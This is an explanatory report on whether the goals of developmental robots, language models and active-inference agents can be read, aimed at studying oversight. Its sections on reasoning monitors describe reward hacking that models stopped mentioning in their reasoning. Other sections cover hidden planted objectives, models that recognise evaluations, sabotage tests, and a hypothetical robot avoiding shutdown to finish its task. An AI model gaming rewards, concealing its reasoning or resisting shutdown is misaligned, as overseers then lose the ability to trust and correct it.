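# Embodied developmental learning and the inspectability of an AI's goals

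## What is being compared, and what does it mean to inspect a goal?

Embodied developmental learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a robot, real or simulated, learns roughly as a young child does. It starts with little knowledge and builds up skills by using its body to act on its surroundings. Most of this research is called developmental robotics, a field that took shape in the early 2000s. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the field as the study of how robots acquire and reorganise their abilities through experience over time.

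Companies build today's best-known AI systems differently, by training a large network to predict human text and then adjusting it with further training. The result is a pretrained language model. Some researchers hope that a system with its own experience and a few built-in motives would have goals that people could read and correct more easily. Others worry that it would pick up drives nobody chose. Testing either view requires clear definitions of "read", "correct" and "drive".

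### Two ways to build a system that pursues goals

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, developers then train it to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, shape its personality and values, and use reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) on mathematics and coding tasks whose answers a program can check. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 describes a similar process of pretraining on internet text and other data, followed by training towards the values in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic also engages workers to pick the better of the model's answers. Any goals such a model has therefore come partly from the people whose writing it learned to predict and partly from whoever scored its output.

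*Bringing up robot* (Blank, Kumar and colleagues, 2005) describes an unusually pure form of the developmental alternative. The designers give the robot a learning procedure and a few reflexes for wandering and avoiding obstacles, but no task. One part of the procedure sorts sensor readings into categories, and another learns to predict which category comes next. A built-in motive makes the robot leave situations that it predicts too easily or cannot predict at all. Once one level of the system accurately predicts the level below it, it takes over control and a new level starts learning above it. Goals are supposed to emerge when places that proved interesting during exploration become destinations. This was more a plan than a result, since Blank and colleagues used set tasks and a teacher in their first experiments because the parts that would make the robot self-driven were not yet in place.

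*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) got further, with a simulated robot. The robot resembles a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. It receives commands made of a verb, a colour and an object, and must learn by trial how to carry them out with its wheels and arm. The researchers trained it on 60 of the 180 possible commands. With a curiosity signal that covered all its senses, it carried out 85.1 per cent of the commands it had never practised. Without curiosity, the figure was 41 per cent after the same amount of training and 80.8 per cent after twice as much, so curiosity mostly made learning faster. The robot also earned a reward for doing what the command said, so it did not run on built-in motives alone. Few developmental systems rely only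 on such motives. *From Language to Drives* (2026) notes that most assume high-level purposes that a designer has hard-coded or supplied in structured form.

Tinker and colleagues built on a theory from neuroscience. Predictive processing is the idea that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on mainly the errors. Active inference extends this to action, since an agent can also remove an error by changing the world to fit the prediction. In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, an alignment researcher, gives the example of someone who predicts a cup of tea in their hand but finds the hand empty. They can drop the prediction or reach for the cup.

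For this to yield useful behaviour, some predictions have to be hard to revise. A person whose body temperature falls puts on a coat instead of just coming to predict cold. In an engineered agent, these predictions make up the preference distribution, which assigns high probability to the observations the agent is built to seek. As Levine puts it, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". The agent also acts to reduce its uncertainty, which is how curiosity arises.

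Kulveit considers the theory's account of perception fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and its account of action less settled. The theory also doesn't divide the two routes cleanly. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue that language models already fit the theory, except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects.

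### The vocabulary, with a robot that tidies a room

Suppose someone tells a household robot to tidy a room, meaning that the toys on the floor should go into the toy box. Robots already do jobs like this. *π0.5* (2025) reports a controller that put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets in real homes it had not been trained in. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that lets a humanoid robot walk, crouch and stretch to clean up a cluttered room. Both controllers are vision-language-action models, which means they are built on a pretrained vision and language model and trained to output movements.

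| Term | Meaning | In the tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The rule that scores what happens to a learning agent during reinforcement learning | One point for each toy that leaves the floor |
| Value function | The agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan | A high estimate whenever the gripper holds a toy above the box |
| World model | A learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given an action | A prediction that a ball, if pushed, will roll under the sofa |
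| Probe | A small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity | A readout of which toy the robot will pick up next |
| Steering | Changing a network's internal activity while it runs in order to change its behaviour | Researchers boost the activity linked to "box", and the robot turns towards the box |
| Specification gaming | Scoring well on the stated reward in a way its author did not want | The robot sweeps the toys under the rug |
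| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions although the training reward was right | The box always stood by the door in training; now it stands by the window, and the robot piles the toys by the door |

The reward function and the value function are easy to confuse. The crane robot receives reward when it achieves the commanded goal. One network, the critic, learns a value function that predicts future reward, and another, the actor, learns movements for which the critic predicts high reward. Tinker and colleagues wrote the reward function, but the value function was learned in training. Studying the reward function therefore shows what the designers scored, but only indirectly what the trained robot will pursue.

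*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the rug trick. An office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it detects no mess might disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a numerical example. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner, but the stand-in reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both scales, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the stand-in and 2 on the owner's scale. Reward hacking is possible in this setting exactly when the two scales rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem a daily practical issue and lists a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without finishing its task.

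Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward has no flaw. Levine warns that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training. A better reward function might stop the robot from hiding toys under the rug, but it would not stop the robot from piling them by the door. If the box never moves during training, even a perfect reward gives "toys in the box" and "toys by the door" the same score. To fix that, the designers would have to move the box during training.

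An agent with a good goal can still act badly if it has false beliefs. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a friendly goal and a map that mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. Similarly, a robot that drops toys into the laundry basket may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal but a world model that misidentifies the basket as the toy box. These errors need different corrections, even though they produce the same behaviour.

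### What a goal is, and four places to read one

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) identifies two distinguishing features of goals. A goal controls behaviour rationally, whereas a desire may not affect behaviour and a habit may not be rational. Goals also combine with each other and with knowledge of the world, so "run the marathon" and "avoid injury" form a joint aim. This report keeps both features and defines a goal as an outcome towards which a system directs its actions, using what it has learned about the world, and towards which it keeps directing them when circumstances change. Levine's thermostat shows why the last clause matters. If someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep chilling the room it was built to warm, so it directs its actions towards a temperature only while nothing around it changes.

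A goal is legible, or inspectable, when an outside observer can identify it well enough to predict what the system will do in new situations. (Levine uses "legible" more broadly, for an AI whose internal concepts people can understand.) An observer might look for it in four places.

**The written objective** may be a reward function, a preference distribution or plain prose. Anthropic's constitution is plain prose, and Askell and Carlsmith concede at the outset of *Claude's Constitution* that the model's behaviour might not always reflect it. Robotics has the same gap. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) distinguish the purpose a person has in mind, the robot's internal stand-in for it, which they call a desire, and the concrete goal that satisfies the desire in a particular place. Some desires are hardwired, such as keeping the battery charged.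 The robot has to learn others from its user, such as tidying the room. They consider matching the desire to the purpose an open problem.

Researchers use probes to inspect **the learned internal representation**. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a maze-like text grid to a goal square. Their probes of the model's internal activity recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, along with plans several moves long. These results are informative, but a map that includes the goal is still a belief about where things are. Finding the toy box's location in the tidying robot's internal activity does not establish that the robot is trying to fill the box.

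**The system's own statements.** Google DeepMind (2025) says that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model can explain its thinking in ordinary language, and that this makes the robot's decisions more transparent. But such explanations may not be accurate. Askell and Carlsmith leave open whether Claude's introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it. Levine observes that current safety practice relies heavily on the text a model writes while reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing any. The developmental route starts at a disadvantage here because the crane robot takes in sentences but outputs only movements.

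**Behaviour** is the only source of evidence available for every system, but Levine points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model. Arghal and colleagues add two practical worries. A system may fail because it lacks the skill rather than the goal, and one with bad goals may behave well while that serves them. In one of their tests, they placed a key in the grid with no door for it to open, and the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent). We cannot tell from these percentages alone whether picking up keys is a weak goal, a habit or a distraction.

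*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems with inferring goals from behaviour, which depends on how the researcher has formalised goals and agents, and with probing for goals, which depends on what the agent's internal states mean.

The four can differ even in a simple case. Suppose the tidying robot's reward goes up as fewer toys are visible to a ceiling camera. During a demonstration, the robot puts the toys in the box, which happens to be the nearest hiding place. Asked what it is doing, it answers that it is putting the toys away. A probe shows that its next move depends on which spots the camera cannot see, and hardly at all on where the box is. An observer who relied on the demonstration and the answer would expect the robot to keep using the box. But if someone moves the box to the far side of the room, the robot puts the toys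 under the rug because that is now the nearest hiding place.

Reading the written objective could have alerted someone to the problem in that story, but it would have misled them in the story of the pile by the door, where the reward was right and the robot had learned something else. None of the four is reliably the best place to look, and agreement among them is better evidence than a clear result from any one.

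### Three tests that can come apart

Whether a system is legible, whether it is corrigible and whether it has unintended drives are separate questions. A corrigible system readily lets people correct, retrain or switch it off. An unintended drive is a lasting tendency to pursue something the system's designers did not choose.

A legible robot need not be corrigible. Suppose the tidying robot's only preference is for a clear floor, and that this preference is published and editable. If the robot plans far enough ahead, anyone can predict that it will avoid being switched off halfway through the job, since that would leave toys on the floor. Conversely, a robot may stop when told to and accept any retraining even though nobody can tell whether it is trying to achieve a tidy room or an empty camera image.

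A legible system can still have drives that its designers didn't intend. Baldassarre and colleagues worry that a robot exploring out of curiosity might search inside someone's bag, break fragile things while handling them, or enter a forbidden room. The designers chose to make the robot curious but didn't choose an interest in bags, even though an observer who watched it for a week might predict that interest very well.

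The tests bear on one another, and corrigibility matters most when a system does badly on the other two. Askell and Carlsmith argue for corrigibility because training is imperfect, so a model could end up with harmful values that nobody intended, and people need to be able to find and fix them. They define it as not undermining legitimate oversight, which requires much less than obedience. But even if a robot accepts every change, its owner still has to know which change to make.

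### A body, staged learning and explicit preferences are separate things

Discussions of child-like AI tend to group together three properties, though actual systems have them in different combinations. The first is having a body. The second is starting with little knowledge and learning in stages from the system's own interaction with the world. A system that learns this way is a developmental learner. The third is having an explicit preference component, a distinct part of the running system that specifies which outcomes it seeks and that people can inspect and edit.

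| System | Body | Staged learning from its own interaction | Explicit preference component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language model | No | No | No |
| Humanoid run by the model that Parada describes | Yes | No | No |
| Small active-inference program | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Robot planned by Blank and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A built-in motive, but no preferred outcome |
| Robot of Tinker and colleagues | Simulated | Yes, though without a planned sequence of stages | Only in the training score |
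| Robot in the scheme of Baldassarre and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Hardwired for some desires, learned for others |

Although its entry is labelled "active inference", the crane robot chooses its actions with a trained network, not by consulting a preference distribution that one could read. Tinker and colleagues did write down what they wanted the robot to seek, namely commanded goals, informative experiences and varied movement, but they used that formula only to train the network. Reading the network's goals therefore poses much the same problem as reading those of any other trained network. An active-inference program that consults explicit preferences for every choice, by contrast, could run on a laptop with no body or developmental history. Evidence that such a program is easy to inspect would support using explicit preferences, but would leave open whether a body or a long development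 helps.

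## How well can the goals of a pretrained language model be read today?

Testing the hope that a child-like learner would have more legible goals requires a baseline, which here is how well we can read the goals of a plain pretrained language model. Such a model has no body, staged learning or explicit preferences, so evidence about it cannot show what any of those properties would add.

Suppose a company asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The model writes that it will repair the faulty function, and a probe of its internal activity recovers the location of the failing test. In a trial run, the model edits the code and the test passes. All of this is equally consistent with a goal of producing working software and a goal of passing tests. Each kind of evidence fails for a different reason. The written plan is evidence of what training has made the model likely to write. The probe shows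 that some information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The trial run shows what the model did under conditions the testers chose.

### What the model writes while it reasons

Most leading models write out their intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is convenient evidence because it is in ordinary language and comes before the action. Developers now commonly have a second language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

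The text is most informative when training has not pushed the model to make it look good. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google mistakenly applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacks, which are shortcuts like sweeping the toys under the rug. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. During training, terms to do with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but the solutions showed 26 per cent more signs of hacking. Counting those terms would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model was cheating much less. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them also rose from 11.2 to 36.4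 per cent. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it.

Even at the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so a monitor reading the text could have found many of them. But Google could calculate the share that went unmentioned only because it could also detect hacks by looking at the solutions. If a goal left no such trace in the output, researchers couldn't calculate how often it went unmentioned, and a chain of thought that omitted the goal would look the same as one where the goal played no part.

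Google's answer is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This removes one cause of unreliable text, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes others. OpenAI tracked how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that predict text better in pretraining also reason better without writing, as do models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for what it wants to measure, but still expects written reasoning to become a weaker basis for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

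A model that could leave its plans out of the text may still write them down, but developers may not know how much it could leave out. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for measuring that control did not exist yet.

### What probes recovered from a model in a maze

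If what a model writes can differ from what it does, the natural next step is to examine its internals. Arghal and colleagues did this in their grid experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. They also tested the same model's behaviour, so the two kinds of evidence are easy to compare. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from having no inner walls to being a full maze. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

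Judged by its behaviour alone, the model looked goal-directed. It made fewer optimal moves on grids that were bigger or had denser walls, as expected if those grids were harder. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers mirrored or rotated a grid, or swapped the start with the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it first fetched the key and then reached the goal in every run.

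The exception was the useless key, which the model picked up in 17 per cent of runs with no door. About 97 per cent of its moves in that test were optimal, but 75 per cent of the few that weren't went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress the association. If they are right, nobody chose to give the model this weak tendency to seek keys, and they found it only because they thought to include a useless key in the test.

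For the internal evidence, the researchers recorded the network's activity at two moments, just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. They then trained probes to take this activity and the coordinates of a square, and to name what was on the square: the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. (A fifth label marked the padding around smaller grids.)

| What the researchers tried to read | Result |
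|---|---|
| Contents of squares, small neural-network probe | About 70% correct; 75.7% at best, on 11 by 11 grids |
| Contents of squares, linear probe, 11 by 11 grids | 39.1% correct |
| Contents of squares, before and after reasoning | 75% correct before, 60% after |
| Next move, before and after reasoning | 41.5% correct before, 66.49% after (25% by guessing) |
| Next five moves, all correct, before reasoning | 7.3% (about 0.1% by guessing) |

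A linear probe only weighs and adds up its inputs, so its poor score means that the network does not store the map in a simple form. The more flexible probe did much better. It correctly labelled the true goal square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it also put the goal label on neighbouring squares. Its single best guess was less than two steps from the right square on average, even on the largest grids. The probe recovered the walls less well than the goal.

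The results also depended on when the model's activity was read. The activity held more information about the map and the long-range plan before the model reasoned than afterwards, when the next move stood out. An inspector who looked only at the moment of action would have seen a clear intention to go left, but learned much less about where the model was ultimately heading.

The decoded maps helped distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief, which behaviour alone cannot do. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if its own blurred map had been accurate. Chance must account for some of these, since there were only four moves to choose from, but the figure suggests that many detours came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a different goal.

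A harder test of a reading is whether changing the activity it was taken from changes the model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. When they did this in a single layer, at the kind of position where their probes had worked, the model's choices barely changed. The choices shifted only when the researchers changed every layer at once, and then only at the text of the grid or immediately before the model gave its move. Editing a goal where a probe had found it would therefore not be enough to correct it, at least with methods this simple. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

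There are two further reasons not to overgeneralize from this result. First, the researchers kept the whole grid in view because the models struggled when fog covered part of it. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and towards known dead ends, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model of late 2025, kept backtracking for no reason. Such mistakes make it hard to identify any goal at all. Second, a robot in a house always has a partial view, and researchers have to deal with that separately when they look inside robot controllers, including those built on language models.

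More importantly, Arghal and colleagues knew the goal in advance because they had written it into the prompt, and they trained their probes on thousands of examples labeled with the right answer. Someone looking for an unintended drive has no such labels to train a probe on.

### Searching for something that somebody has hidden

In an auditing experiment, one group of researchers plants a tendency in a model, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues took this approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned it into a benchmark, *AuditBench*, that is large enough for statistical analysis.

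The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours, such as flattery, were easy to notice, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, would appear only when the relevant subject came up. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with that behaviour. At first, many of the copies disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods of different strength. This produced 56 models.

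The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many versions from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's guess at the user's next message, likewise in many versions | 53.2% |
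| A forced opening for the model's answer, likewise in many versions | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the network's internals. They worked by getting the model to produce text outside its usual role many times, because its training not to confess had less effect there. Without the helper, the investigator had to devise its own prompts and did no better with these techniques than with plain chat.

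Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Steering towards honesty made the investigator perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up accurate clues and still not help, because the investigator barely used the tool, could not pick out the clues from the noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from them. Legibility requires a prediction as well as a readout, so the investigator's ability to use clues matters as much as the quality of the probe.

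It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to the models of late 2026. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind the current best models, and a stronger one would presumably find more. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous. Flattery and self-promotion are also closer to habits than to goals, since they involve no planning towards an outcome, and the investigator reliably caught both with chat alone because they showed up in ordinary answers. Perhaps the most worrying finding is the gap between the two ways of planting a behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the gain over plain chat was modest, and it largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. A good deal of ordinary training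 also works by demonstration, without documents describing the drives it accidentally instils.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Developers and government testers also observe how models behave in staged situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they could sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage. In later tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 did not initiate any sabotage either, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6.

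UK AISI does not treat the clean results as proof of good goals. It tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of the test.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties on which monitoring depends are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may not have concluded that it was, and its behaviour may not have changed, but there are very few runs in which the testers can be confident that the thought had no effect.

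Anthropic has also looked in the network's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test affects a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews the published results for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

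The results, cheema complains, don't show the direction or size of the effect. Awareness of a test may have made the model more careful, or it may have changed its choices in ways that hardly matter for safety. The complaint seems fair. Without comparing the same model's conduct when it does and doesn't suspect a test, we can't infer from either the 43 or the 96 per cent how much to discount good behaviour, only that some discount may be due.

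A developmental learner might have an advantage here. Language models learn from human writing, which includes much about how people test AI. A robot that had read none of it would have less information for recognizing a test, although it could still learn to tell the laboratory floor from the kitchen floor and act differently on each.

### What watching cannot settle

Even if the testers solved that problem and the system always behaved naturally, an observer still could not predict what it would do in some new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. The result holds even when the system always picks the best action according to its world model, its beliefs about the results of its actions are correct in the setting where people have watched it, and the observer knows what it is trying to maximise.

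The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Records from many patients show the following.

| | Good blood pressure, good outcome | Good blood pressure, bad outcome | Poor blood pressure, good outcome | Poor blood pressure, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
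| Treatment B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

B does better overall, with 60 per cent good outcomes against 40, so the system chooses B. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

B isn't certain to win again, even though it never failed in patients with good blood pressure, because those patients may differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded. The records don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond if a drug corrected their blood pressure. With B, all of them might do badly or all might do well, so the total success rate could lie anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. With A, it could lie anywhere from 20 to 80. Bellot and colleagues construct two complete world models that agree with every entry in the records. B beats A by 80 per cent to 20 in one, and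 A beats B by 80 to 40 in the other. The system could have learned either, and the observer can't tell which.

The general rule follows the same reasoning. Write *z* for the new condition, and take the simplest case, in which the outcome is either good or bad and the observer has no further details about the individual patient. The observer can rule out an action *d\** exactly when some other action *d* satisfies

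$$P_d(z, \text{good}) > P_{d^*}(z, \text{good}) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

The left side is the worst that *d* could do under the new condition, and the right side is the best that *d\** could do. For the medical AI, ruling out A would require 0.4 to exceed 0.8, and ruling out B would require 0.2 to exceed 1. Neither holds, so the observer can't rule out either. The rule works in both directions, so whenever the inequality fails for every alternative, some world model fits all the observations and makes *d\** the best choice. A better analysis of the same records therefore wouldn't help.

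Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action remains. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the excluded action is the dangerous one. A fully legible goal would need something closer to strong predictability. The observer knew the medical AI's goal from the start but still could not predict what it would do, because its beliefs were hidden. Prediction is harder still if the observer also has to guess the goal.

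A little algebra shows that the inequality can hold only if the new condition was already present in more than half of the observed cases, averaged over the two actions. Let *z* stand for "the model does not suspect a test", and suppose for illustration that this was true in 4 per cent of the observed runs. The left side could then be at most 0.04, while the right side would be at least 0.96, so the runs would not exclude any action for when the model no longer suspects a test. This is a worst case, since it allows a model's beliefs about tested and untested situations to be entirely unrelated. Most people would expect some continuity between them, but the test results themselves could not support that expectation.

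The theorem limits what people can learn by watching a system, but experiments can reveal more. If the hospital made the second drug available for a few patients and let the system choose, the choice would show which goal it had. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design the system's surroundings could in principle identify its goal, provided that the system sees everything relevant, acts optimally and carries its goal over perfectly to new settings. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. Such an experiment also works only if the system treats it as real.

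Bellot and colleagues argue that their results strengthen the case for designing an AI's world model, or working out what the AI has learned, if people want its behaviour to be predictable. Researchers have to reconstruct a pretrained language model's world model from the network's activity, and so far they have recovered an imprecise map of a small maze.

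## Can an observer read the preferences of an active-inference agent?

Even someone who knew the goal of the medical AI at the end of the last section could not predict what it would do, because nobody could see what it believed about the two treatments. A classic active-inference agent's beliefs are visible, because its designers write its beliefs about the world and its preferences into separate tables of numbers, and the program uses both whenever it acts. If people can look up the goals of any AI system, they should be able to look up the goals of this kind.

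*A Retrospective on Active Inference* (Millidge, 2024) describes active inference as a small academic subfield that offers a theory of how brains and other systems choose actions and how they should choose them. Only the prescriptive part matters here, since the theory could be wrong about brains and still yield agents whose preferences are easy to read. The evidence mainly concerns explicit preferences. Most active-inference agents have no body, and few develop in stages.

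### The parts of the agent

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a T-shaped maze small enough to work through by hand. Cheese and an electric shock are placed at random, one at the end of each arm, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has the cheese. The agent makes two moves, each of them Left, Right or Cue. It cannot leave an arm once it has entered, so it sees the same thing again whatever it does next. The best course is to visit the cue and then take the cheese.

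The agent has a list of hidden states of the world, which it never observes directly, and a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Three hidden states are enough for the first move: stuck in an arm, at a cue that points left, and at a cue that points right.

An observation model gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. An agent stuck in an arm sees cheese or a shock, each with probability one half, while an agent at a left-pointing cue is certain to see "left". A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Left and Right both lead to the stuck state, and Cue leads to one of the two cue states with equal probability. These two models make up the agent's world model. After each observation, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule or, in larger problems, by an approximation to it.

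The preference distribution also assigns probabilities to observations, but the agent uses these to evaluate plans. A value of 0.6 for cheese sets how strongly the prospect of cheese counts in favour of a plan. It doesn't mean that the agent expects cheese six times out of ten. Wilson and colleagues treat the preference distribution as the agent's desires and the updated probabilities of the hidden states as its beliefs.

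A plan is a sequence of actions. The agent gives each plan *π* a score, the expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o \mid C)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big)\big]$$

Here *o* is an observation, *s* a hidden state, *C* the preferences and *Q* the agent's beliefs. The first term is the average log preference probability of the observations the plan might produce, weighted by how likely each observation is, with the sign reversed. Plans that lead to unwanted observations therefore get a high score. The second term is the expected information gain, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the agent's belief after an observation differs from its belief before it. A plan can therefore do well either because it leads to something the agent prefers or because the agent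 learns from it.

The last part is a rule for choosing a plan based on the scores. In *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019), the probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−*G*/*β*), where *G* is the plan's score and *β* is a temperature. At a very low temperature, the agent almost always picks the plan with the lowest score. At a higher temperature, it often picks others.

### What the preferences alone would predict

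Wilson and colleagues give their agent a preference for cheese and an aversion to shocks. We set the preference numbers ourselves, at 0.6 for cheese, 0.1 for a shock and 0.15 for each of the two cue signals. As in the original, the agent looks only one move ahead. We also assume that it always picks the move with the lowest score.

An arm offers cheese or a shock with equal probability, so its preference term is −(½ ln 0.6 + ½ ln 0.1), or 1.407. The information gain is zero in this model because "stuck in an arm" is a single hidden state and the agent is certain that Left or Right will put it there. Seeing cheese or a shock therefore doesn't change its belief about which state it is in, and the total for Left or Right is also 1.407.

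At the cue, the agent will see one of two signals, each with a preference of 0.15, so the preference term is −ln 0.15, or 1.897. The agent also learns from the signal which of two equally likely states it is in. This information gain of ln 2, or 0.693 (one bit), lowers the total to 1.204.

The agent goes to the cue first. Someone who read only its preferences would have predicted that it would go straight into an arm, because an arm scores 1.407 and the cue scores 1.897, and lower is better. On the second move the agent has nothing left to learn, and it chooses the arm with the cheese, which scores 0.511, over the arm with the shock, which scores 2.303.

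An observer who works out the whole formula gets the right answer. But the formula depends on the exact strength of the preferences as well as their order, and on choices that are not in the list of preferences. Three variations on the same maze show how easily the first move can change.

| Agent | Score for Left or Right | Score for Cue | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.407 | 1.204 | Cue |
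| Preferences squared, then rescaled to add up to one | 1.934 | 2.222 | Left or Right |
| Original preferences, with the cheese's location as a hidden state | 0.714 | 1.204 | Left or Right |
| Equal preference for all four observations | 1.386 | 0.693 | Cue |

Squaring the preferences doesn't change their order, with cheese first and the shock last, but it doubles the differences between plans on the preference term. The information gain stays at ln 2, which no longer offsets the cue's low score on that term.

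The next variation leaves the preferences unchanged. If the designers had listed the cheese's location among the hidden states, entering an arm would reveal it too, and the agent would get the same ln 2 for gambling as for looking at the cue. An observer therefore has to know how the designers divided the world into states.

When all the preferences are equal, the preference table shows no goal, yet the agent still visits the cue every time. *Demystified and compared* presents this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, since the agent explores sensibly even without a reward. For an inspector, this means some of the agent's purposeful behaviour comes from the formula rather than the part labelled "preferences".

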